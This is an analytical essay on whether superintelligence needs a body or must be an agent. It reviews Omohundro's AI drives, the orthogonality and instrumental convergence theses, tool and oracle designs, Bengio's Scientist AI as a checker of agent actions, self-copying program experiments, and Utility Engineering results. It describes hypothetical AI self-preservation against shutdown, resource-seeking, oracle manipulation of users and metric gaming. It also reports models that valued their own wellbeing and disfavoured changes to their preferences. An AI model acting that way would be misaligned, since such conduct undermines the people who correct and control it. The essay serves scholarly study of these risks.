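Beaulieu and Kriegman deny that moving through physical space is special. A robot that can walk round a box can choose what it sees next, so it may learn about boxes from fewer examples. But a program with enough recordings could learn the same things, and choosing a word is in principle the same kind of problem as choosing where to step. They call today's robots "glamour muscles" because these machines copy the outward form of living bodies but don't help to build or maintain themselves.

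In their view, a system is embodied if it continually works to keep itself in existence and can change what it is in the process. A program that cannot move might meet this definition, while a walking, talking robot with a fixed design would not. They suggest that a language model could have something like a body in language if it helped determine how people use words, as well as learning how they already use them.

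There is a good case that robots lack something animals have. But that something is close to being alive, which the definitions of superintelligence do not require. A machine could outdo every physicist, lawyer and novelist without caring whether its battery ran out.

In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who studies how robots and children learn, says there is no general answer to how much intelligence depends on a body, because each kind of intelligence suits the problems of its own surroundings. Ants handle extreme climates that people cope with badly, so from an ant's point of view human intelligence is not so good. A body is central for an agent that lives among physical things, but may be less so for one that does not. Oudeyer also thinks it would be very difficult for a system without a human body to understand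 language as people do, because many meanings depend on what a body can do. For example, people understand "heavy" partly through having tried to lift things.

The most direct argument against the thesis comes from Ma and Narayanan. They agree that symbols need grounding, meaning a consistent link to something outside the symbols. But they argue that a digital environment can provide it. They define intelligence as the possession of four properties and ask what each one needs:

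- *Motivation.* The agent has to rank some situations above others, and the ranking has to refer to something outside its symbols. A bank balance would do.
- *Prediction.* This needs no grounding at all, since language models predict text extremely well from text alone.
- *An understanding of causes.* The agent has to act, see what happens and act again, in surroundings that follow consistent rules. A file system meets this requirement as well as a kitchen does.
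- *Learning from experience.* The agent needs feedback and a way to improve. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error, with no physical board.

None of the four explicitly requires a body, so they conclude that intelligence does not require one.

The argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence, as Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. The conclusion would not follow if intelligence included knowing how to carry a sleeping child upstairs. The examples also don't establish the conclusion. A chess program shows that software can learn from experience within a game, but this is far from showing that one agent could have all four properties to a human degree. Their internet agent would show this, but it is hypothetical.

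They answer the objection that computers are physical objects by saying that a computer's physical form does not influence its computations. This is true of the answer to a sum, which is the same on a phone and a supercomputer. It is less true of an agent that has to finish the sum before the power fails, because the hardware affects how long the sum takes.

Beaulieu and Kriegman think an agent can work out what causes what from a sufficiently large set of relevant observations, while Ma and Narayanan think it has to act. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so someone who had only ever watched it might think the needle brings the storm. They would soon learn otherwise if they pushed the needle down by hand. But they could also learn this by reading about somebody else's experiment, so observations may be enough if they include the results of other people's actions. Neither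 way of learning requires a human body.

### Text-trained models and robots

Turing's doubt about language has proved wrong in practice. Developers train language models mainly on text, and the models translate, converse and write programs without having moved about. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which such models passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The result shows that software can learn to use language very well without a body, though it does not show that the models understand words as people do.

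People with bodies wrote nearly all the text that these models learn from. A model can correctly state that a wet plate is slippery because many people have dropped one and written about it. The models' success is therefore strong evidence against the claim that every intelligent agent needs a body of its own, but much weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence must draw on somebody's bodily experience.

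Robots have progressed more slowly, at least at general physical work. Jiang and colleagues, who believe that embodiment is the most promising route to AGI, report high success rates at handling objects in untidy surroundings. They also say that a shortage of training data is a critical bottleneck for robots that learn to turn sensor input directly into movement. Companies collect this data by having people guide robots through tasks, or by simulating accidents too rare or dangerous to stage. Jiang and colleagues consider robots that surpass human intelligence a distant objective.

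The shortage of data may explain much of the difference. People have spent centuries writing down what they think, but hardly anyone has recorded the pressure of each finger while tying a shoelace. If so, the lead of text-trained models reflects which records existed, and is weaker evidence about whether bodies matter to thinking. That lead still counts against Ma and Narayanan's prediction that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form. Robot builders now also use language models to help their machines interpret instructions and plan. This reverses the order in which a child learns, since she handles cups for a year or more before she can talk about them.

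Some activities that people care about, such as playing the violin and surgery, are partly physical, which makes them hard cases for Good's definition. Surgery is the more important of the two. A machine without a body might plan an operation better than any surgeon and still need a surgeon or a robot to carry it out. Bostrom's definition refers to cognitive performance, so the lack of hands would not disqualify the machine if it could learn a surgeon's judgement without them. Part of a surgeon's skill is noticing how tissue gives under the knife, and nobody yet knows whether a machine without hands could learn that judgement.

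## Whether a superintelligence has to be an agent, 2008 to 2026

Good, Vinge and Bostrom define superhuman intelligence by ability alone, and in Legg and Hutter's measure the goals come from the tester. Most arguments that a superintelligence would be dangerous nevertheless assume an agent with an aim of its own. They usually go like this:

1. The machine has a goal that concerns the world, and it acts to bring that goal about.
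2. The goal could be almost anything, because intelligence does not guarantee good aims.
3. Almost any such goal gives the machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and gather resources.
4. The machine is able to do these things even when people object.

Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine's goal could be anything and that most goals would lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Their critics either doubt that these goals would lead to that behaviour or propose machines that have no goals about the world.

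### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

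Omohundro begins his argument with self-improvement. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he points out that a change to the robot's software affects every game it will ever play. A better algorithm would help it in all of those games, while a change that accidentally altered its goal would do lasting damage by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely and make its goal explicit before changing anything. Omohundro doubts that designers could stop it from improving itself. If they gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it could build another program to do the forbidden calculations.

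The robot would also try to remove inconsistencies in what it wants. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she likes better, after three moves she is back where she started and three dollars poorer. An agent avoids such losses by acting as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. It then has reason to keep those numbers from being changed, much as Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a rational machine would keep its top goal. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might gain by making itself want revenge, if others could see this and were therefore afraid to harm it.

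*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of options it was designed to search. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which compare only legal moves. Stopping someone from pulling out the plug is not a legal move, so more computing power only makes these programs better at chess. The objection has less force against a program that can send messages, run commands and predict the effects, because its options may include ways of staying switched on. Omohundro's argument therefore requires the robot to have a goal, a model of the world that includes itself, and a way to affect the switch.

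### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the claims about goals and about behaviour as two separate theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

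The thesis has three main premises:

- "Intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.
- This skill can serve any end, just as someone who is good at planning journeys can plan one to anywhere.
- Learning more does not force an agent to give up its final goal.

Bostrom supports the last premise with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. His argument does not depend on Hume, because an existing desire might be strong enough to override any motive that new beliefs bring. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that this argument assumes a machine's final goals could be both stable and overwhelming. Bostrom also accepts some minor limits. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

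The orthogonality thesis depends largely on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at achieving goals. Bostrom discusses an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests "efficiency" as a better word, which makes the thesis sound much less surprising.

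In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass people concerns general intelligence, which in humans includes asking whether a goal is worth having, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching a given goal. Bostrom's early definitions of superintelligence give this objection some support, because they list general wisdom among the fields in which it would excel. But a machine could give people excellent advice about which goals are worthwhile without applying it to itself, much as a historian can explain a religion without converting to it.

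The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom separately claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Modern methods make this less certain. A developer who trains a model on human writing gets a good deal of humanlike behaviour without specifying it, and has no obvious way to make calculating pi the model's only goal.

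### The instrumental convergence thesis

An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He discusses five, each with exceptions.

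| Instrumental value | Why it helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Copies with the same goal can do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | Its later actions will still serve the present goal | Others may trust it only if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping promises |
| Better thinking | It will make better decisions | It may have reliable experts to ask |
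| Better technology | It will get more from the same materials | Development may cost more than it brings in |
| More resources | Most projects need matter, energy or computing | Rivals may already hold them |

Inferring that an agent is likely to pursue a value because it would be useful requires further premises. The agent's goal has to extend into the future, because an agent that cares only about the present moment gains nothing by surviving beyond it. The agent also has to recognise that the value would help, which Bostrom thinks is more likely the more intelligent the agent is. Finally, the benefits of pursuing the value must outweigh the drawbacks by the agent's own standards.

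One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that keeps acquiring resources even though its goal is only to make 32 paperclips. Suppose the machine maximises the probability that it has made 32 good ones, and calculates that probability as 99 per cent when it finishes. It might have miscounted, or one clip might be slightly too short. If each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent, then 99.99, then 99.999. The gain shrinks tenfold each time but never reaches zero, and the machine has no other goal to pursue. It therefore has a reason to acquire better measuring equipment, computers to check the measurements and defences for the clips, without limit. People could interfere with this by using the same electricity or by switching the machine off before the next inspection.

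The machine would stop checking if each inspection carried a small penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 percentage points. The first inspection gains 0.9 points and the second 0.09, so both are worthwhile, but the third would gain only 0.009 and the machine stops. Even with a penalty of a billionth of a point, it would stop after nine inspections. Bostrom acknowledges that the endless checking depends on inspections having no relevant downside. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible is harder to stop in this way, because the millionth clip counts as much as the first.

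### How strong the reasons are

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. An AI did not evolve, so they expect it to have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun has also cited orangutans as an example of animals that are highly intelligent but live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating others.

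Omohundro replies in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that the chess robot needs no instinct, because staying on is a means to playing chess. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for the same reason. He says that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although most people do it to avoid trouble.

LeCun is right that intelligence does not make an agent value survival for its own sake, but this does not answer the argument that an agent would seek survival as a means to its other goals. His better answer is that designers would be foolish to give a powerful machine a single goal and no safeguards. The architecture he has proposed is itself an agent that plans to meet objectives within built-in guardrails, so he and Omohundro disagree largely about how hard it is to build guardrails that work.

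Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, put instrumental convergence into mathematical form. In a simplified case, a robot can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the value of each outcome is drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the best choice for three-quarters of possible goals. If it offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the best choice for 99 per cent.

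But developers choose among designs for real machines rather than leaving the goals to chance, and they would reject a delivery robot that fought its operators. The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Dividing "off" into a hundred outcomes, according to what people did next, would give a different fraction.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed that an agent's desires are random, but found only some of the tendencies Bostrom predicted. Such an agent would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that give it more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give weak support at best to a prediction of catastrophe. A preference for keeping options open could still lead to self-preservation in situations where being switched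 off would remove most of the agent's options.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the claim that an agent will tend to keep its goals. Means-end rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it does not later fail to pursue one of its own goals. For example, a woman who wants to learn the piano might take a pill that removes the wish, and afterwards she would not be neglecting anything she wanted. The difficulty is that she still wants to learn when she takes the pill, and taking it makes learning less likely.

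In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a fortune gives more power than a friendship with the minister to someone who wants to build a railway, but may give less to someone who wants to stop one. He argues that the claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. It therefore predicts less about today's systems than about a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else.

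### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

All these arguments are about agents. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers four kinds of superintelligent system, including one that is not meant to be an agent.

| Kind | What it does | How it might deal with malaria in one district |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Names the villages where spraying would help most |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Organises the spraying and stops |
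| Sovereign | Pursues a broad, long-term aim without further commands | Keeps the district free of malaria for decades by whatever means it thinks best |
| Tool | Runs like ordinary software, with no aim of its own | Ranks the villages on a map when a health worker opens it |

An oracle is usually an agent whose goal is to answer well, so it can have some of the same motives as the chess robot. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. An oracle that forecast bread prices, for instance, could forecast very accurately if it got the government to fix them. It would have this motive only if its goal covered its record over many questions, because an oracle concerned only with its present answer would gain nothing from making later questions easier.

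Bostrom thought that a genie and a sovereign differed little, because a genie told to end malaria everywhere would have to do much of what a sovereign does, and for just as long. He also had doubts about tools, because a program that searches widely enough for solutions may find one that meets the stated test but defeats its purpose. Asked for the cheapest way to keep a pollution meter below its limit, it might recommend moving the meter. The program might also have to manage its own time and computing power during the search, and could come to behave like an agent in doing so. Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to let this happen.

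An oracle with the necessary abilities could meet his definition of superintelligence. It is less clear whether a tool would meet it if the tool could not run a business but could tell a manager what to do every minute. The manager and the tool together would outdo any rival firm, but they would be a combination of person and machine, like Vinge's PhD with a good workstation.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

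Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI as a tool rather than an agent in a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of that critique, uses Google Maps as its model. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. An agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Programmers could make a tool by leaving out the step that carries out the action, if they can separate it from the calculation.

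Karnofsky thinks it is a category error to say that such a program wants anything, so it would have no reason to trick its users. He distinguishes it from an oracle that people have locked up because they fear what it wants. He also complains that Omohundro assumes the point in dispute by defining an AI as something with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. The complaint is fair, because Omohundro's argument applies to agents and cannot show that a superintelligence must be one.

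Karnofsky anticipated several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and leave the decision to people. If someone used the tool to improve itself, the process could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a better tool. Some programmers might build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought better security was the remedy, because people in such a hurry would ignore any theory of safe goals.

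Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps makes the problem look too easy, because it can work out the length of any route and a driver can understand the answer. A chess program that had to justify its move in full would produce a tree of billions of positions. A superintelligent tool would therefore have to select what to tell people, which would require a model of the listener and a standard for a good explanation.

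The advice a program gives depends on how it scores the options. Suppose that a program advises dieters. People who stick to plan A lose 10 kg, but only 20 per cent do so. Plan B takes off 4 kg, and 80 per cent stick to it. Plan A wins by 10 to 4 if the program scores each plan by the result for someone who follows it. If it instead uses the average result for everyone shown the plan, B wins by 3.2 to 2, and any wording that gets more people to comply raises the score, true or not. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recommends the first method, in which the program estimates costs, benefits and risks on the assumption that the client accepts the advice. He admits that competition may still favour programs with appealing and misleading messages.

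So a tool need not have a reason to manipulate anyone if its makers choose the right score and its users keep judging its advice. One commenter on Karnofsky's text imagined a program that works out a plan for peace on earth and waits for a user to press Enter. If the user always presses Enter, the program and the user together behave like an agent.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) took the risks of advanced AI more seriously than he had before. He had guessed that experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know the field, he no longer thought so. This change of mind about the experts does not by itself show that a powerful tool is impossible.

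### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single superintelligent mind. In his model, many systems each perform a task, such as translating a book or designing a part. AI can increasingly develop new services too, so the whole collection could become superintelligent and keep improving without any one system rewriting itself. The collection might then meet Bostrom's 2014 definition of a collective superintelligence, though it would not be a single intellect.

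Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small one. The only goal of Google's translation system is to translate the sentence it is given. That could remain its only goal if it were far more intelligent, and acquiring a power station would not help it. Drexler also argues that nearly all practical tasks have natural limits of scope and time, and that developers who optimise a system for its task will remove wasted effort, leaving it no spare time to think about taking over the world.

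He concedes that the collection as a whole would gather resources and improve its technology, as the world economy already does. But he thinks it would not need a will to do this, just as a plant does not need one to grow towards the light. The comparison is reasonable but offers limited comfort, because an economy can do great harm that nobody in it intends.

Drexler's claim that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" is his most doubtful one. A customer who wants a bridge can buy design services, but one who wants more money might prefer a program that finds its own ways to make it. Drexler himself warns that a program with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts might profit by betting against a company's shares and crashing a power grid. He also says that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that linked services might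 develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that people will probably build self-modifying general agents unless someone actively prevents it. His model shows that superintelligent abilities need not take the form of one agent, but not that they will stay in any other form.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Its world model produces theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers train ordinary chatbots to imitate people and then to please them, whereas a Scientist AI would treat what people write as evidence. If a suspect writes "I did not take the money", it would record that he wrote this and separately estimate how likely it was to be true.

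One proposed use of the Scientist AI is to check the actions of AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The Scientist AI assigns a probability of 96 per cent to the theory that the folder holds temporary files, and 4 per cent to the theory that it holds the only copy of the payroll. Deleting temporary files would do no harm, but deleting the payroll would have a 90 per cent chance of doing serious harm. The total risk of serious harm is 0.04 × 0.9, or 3.6 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the Scientist AI blocks the action, whereas a system that considered only the more probable theory would allow it.

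The proposal answers some of the worries about oracles, since the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals about what happens after it answers. Its predictions could still affect the world. If it announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. One remedy is to ask it what would happen if nobody saw the answer. It is harder to prevent someone from repeatedly asking which action is most likely to make a company rich and carrying out the answer, which would make the Scientist AI the planning part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues offered a research plan, not a finished system, so it was also unknown whether a machine built this way could match the abilities of one trained by acting.

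### Whether thinking itself needs autonomy

Some critics of tool AI think this last difficulty is unavoidable. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky says that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick good answers out of all the possible ones. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* similarly argues that a system should learn and reason better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which other programs to run. If so, autonomy is part of intelligence, and a tool would always be less intelligent than an agent.

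Hard problems require some autonomy, but a program can pursue a goal within a calculation without having goals about the world. A program that proves a difficult theorem has to choose thousands of steps without a person directing each one, though all those choices can concern the proof. A chess program decides which lines to examine in depth to find a good move, but it makes no plans about its owner or its power supply. DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020 by learning from existing data, without choosing any experiments.

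The argument is stronger when the existing data do not contain the answer. Someone looking for a new drug has to choose an experiment, see the result and choose again. Karnofsky's tool would recommend each experiment and wait for approval. If approval takes a day, a round with a one-hour experiment takes 25 hours, but a month-long experiment takes only about 3 per cent longer. The tool's disadvantage is therefore smallest in work where experiments are slow.

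So intelligence seems to involve choosing the steps of a solution autonomously, but not wanting anything beyond the solution. The choosing and the wanting are hardest to separate in work such as running a company, where the steps are actions in the world and the task has no natural end.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

Even if tools could be as intelligent as agents, buyers might prefer agents, which can act without waiting for human approval. A car that had to ask permission before correcting a skid could act too late. If a program can propose 1,000 actions an hour but a person takes a minute to check each one, the person can check only 60 an hour. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* concludes that agents will be more capable than tools and will also outcompete them in the market.

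The prediction about the market has largely come true. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and the following month Anthropic previewed the coding agent that its staff now rely on. Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools. Any plan that depends on developers choosing not to build agents now looks unrealistic.

These products also show how little separates a tool from an agent. A language model that answers questions becomes an agent when another program prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, returns the result to it and repeats. Developers also train models for this work, which makes them much better at it, but a model trained this way can still answer a single question and stop. Karnofsky was right that one system can run in either mode, and his commenters were right that a tool is easy to turn into an agent.

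The evidence on Drexler's model is mixed. Four years later, he wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years* that it fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Most commercial agents do perform limited tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and then stop. But he expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems working together, and companies now sell single models that translate, write programs and help with research.

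None of this shows that a superintelligence has to be an agent. Sales show what people choose to build, and a system that only answered questions might still surpass everyone at the work people gave it. The success of coding agents also doesn't show that they have final goals of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. An agent that fixes a fault in a program gets its goal from a customer and has no reason to keep pursuing it once the program works, unless training has also given the agent aims that nobody specified.

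## Whether agents with goals arise without being designed: experiments, 1991 to 2026

Since 1991, researchers have tested whether software acquires aims that nobody specified, using small programs that copy themselves and, more recently, language models and large groups of AI agents. The conclusions each experiment supports depend heavily on how much its designers built in at the start.

### Tierra

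Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote the first program, the "ancestor", by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. A run goes as follows:

1. Ray puts one ancestor into a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he calls the soup.
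2. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a free block of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.
3. The programs take short turns on the processor. None can overwrite another's memory, but any of them can read and run another's code.
4. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. Older programs and those that cause errors generally go first.
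5. Copying is slightly unreliable. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error.

The ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. If one flipped bit turns the second pattern into the first, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that have no copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when they search for the missing routine, they may find a neighbour's and run it. Ray called them parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

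Later, some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. Others took over the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. A 61-instruction kind could copy itself only next to a similar program, and a 27-instruction kind exploited this.

Ray programmed none of these relationships. He argued that they showed a demanding kind of emergence, because the standard of success had changed. At first a program did well if it copied itself efficiently, but once there were parasites, it also had to resist them. No line of Ray's code rewarded resistance, so it is a clear case of an ability that arose by selection without anyone specifying it.

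Ray still wrote the ancestor himself, and he designed a language of only 32 instructions so that programs would often survive a random change. In the longest runs that did not favour any particular program size, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, program length jumped from about 80 instructions to between 400 and 800 and mostly stayed there. Two populations died out, probably because their programs had grown too long to copy without errors. Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two programs that could reproduce only together, but he did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved.

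### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself, so it could not show whether self-copying would arise without being designed. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts Tierra with experiments that start without such a program, including work in which John Koza found self-copying programs by random search.

The best-known recent experiment of this kind comes from a team at Google. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used a very simple programming language called BFF, whose ten instructions move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, add or subtract one, and repeat a step. The main experiment worked like this:

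1. Fill a soup with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values and only ten of them are instructions, so most of each string does nothing.
2. Pick two strings at random, join them end to end and run the result as one program. The program and its data share the same string, so it can overwrite either half.
3. Stop when the program ends, or after it has read 8,192 characters.
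4. Cut the string in two, put both halves back and repeat with other pairs. In most runs, also change a few bytes at random.

Nothing in this procedure rewards copying. To find out whether copiers had taken over, the team compressed the contents of the soup, since thousands of copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, copiers took over within 16,000 rounds.

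The team then tested whether the runs had begun, by chance, with a string that could already copy itself. After 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the team planted one hand-written copier at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. These figures imply that a copier was present at or near the start in only about 1.4 per cent of runs. Removing the random changes made little difference, and in one such version about half the runs produced a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

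In a follow-up, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the original paper, dispute that explanation. In *BFF*, they built a test for individual copiers. It runs a program beside random bytes for five generations, repeats this on separate strings, and checks how much of the program survives in the same positions. This let them time the first appearance of a copier, which may happen long before a takeover or without one. They then compared the soup with a process that generates fresh random strings without any interaction.

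| How the strings arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with instructions making up about half the bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Purely random strings were about six times slower than the soup, but random strings with more instructions in them were much faster. Interaction therefore isn't an especially powerful way to find a copier, though it helps because the soup shifts its own mix of bytes towards a more useful one. When the researchers instead changed one byte in a hundred in existing strings, with every new value equally likely, the first copier took 440 million tests to find, so the fast results depended on someone choosing a good mix of bytes.

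Interaction matters more for the spread of copiers than for their first appearance. A copier that never meets another string cannot spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from building longer pieces from copied ones, copiers still appeared but did not take over. So the first copier can arise by chance, and selection begins only once there are copies to compete.

Whether copiers appear also depends on the programming language. The 2024 team tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and no copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A specific sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. More than one sequence may work, which would improve the odds, but they still seem to have been too low. Copiers did appear on a simulated Z80, a real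 microprocessor. The early ones copied themselves through the processor's stack, a temporary store, and were replaced by better ones that used instructions for copying blocks of memory.

### Why a self-copier is not yet an agent with goals

Some of these programs may be agents in the broad sense that covers thermostats and computer viruses. A Tierra program searches part of its surroundings for a piece of code and acts on what it finds. The simplest BFF copiers do less, because they overwrite their neighbour in the same way whatever it contains.

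Neither kind has a goal in the sense that matters to arguments about superintelligence. An agent with a goal tries something else when its first method fails, as a cat does when it finds the kitchen door shut and goes to the window. If a Tierra parasite finds no copying routine within reach, it has no other method to try, so it produces an error and moves closer to deletion. Its descendants may have another method, but only because of a chance mutation. Similarly, the versions of a chain letter that people copy most become common, which can be explained without supposing that the letter has plans.

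The programs also do some of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts of goal-driven machines, such as occupying memory and using processor time. Selection produces this behaviour without any final goal, so gathering resources is weak evidence that a program has such a goal.

### How "Utility Engineering" measured preferences

Developers train language models on text without listing what the models should value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked in *Utility Engineering* whether models acquire consistent preferences anyway. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked which state each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They also swapped the order of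 the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

The answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the team gave each outcome a range of values instead of a single one. The range is a bell curve with a mean μ, which is how much the model values the outcome on average, and a variance σ², which is how much that value fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

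*P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),*

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5. The number in the brackets is 1, so the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If the means were equal, it would choose each half the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers check whether they also predict choices left out of the fitting. If they do, one ranking explains most of what the model chose.

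Such a ranking predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to three such pairs are cycles, so a model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

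The team then tested whether the rankings were structured like a rational agent's. The value that larger models gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. The value of a state also reflected how much more likely it made a good result, as it would for an agent with instrumental goals. On open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

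No developer would have chosen some of these rankings. The team calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated about ten lives in the United States as worth one in Japan, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed. But they tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

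Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense. If so, they emerged through training. But the team also found that different models' preference rankings grew more alike with scale, and suggested that overlapping training text was the cause. It is therefore unclear how much a model has preferences of its own and how much it reproduces patterns in human writing. The team did not regard its results as evidence that current models resist being changed.

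### Do the rankings guide behaviour?

To count as a goal, a preference has to affect an agent's actions. A consistent ranking is not enough, because someone might rank 500 films without contradicting herself and do nothing to get a sequel made.

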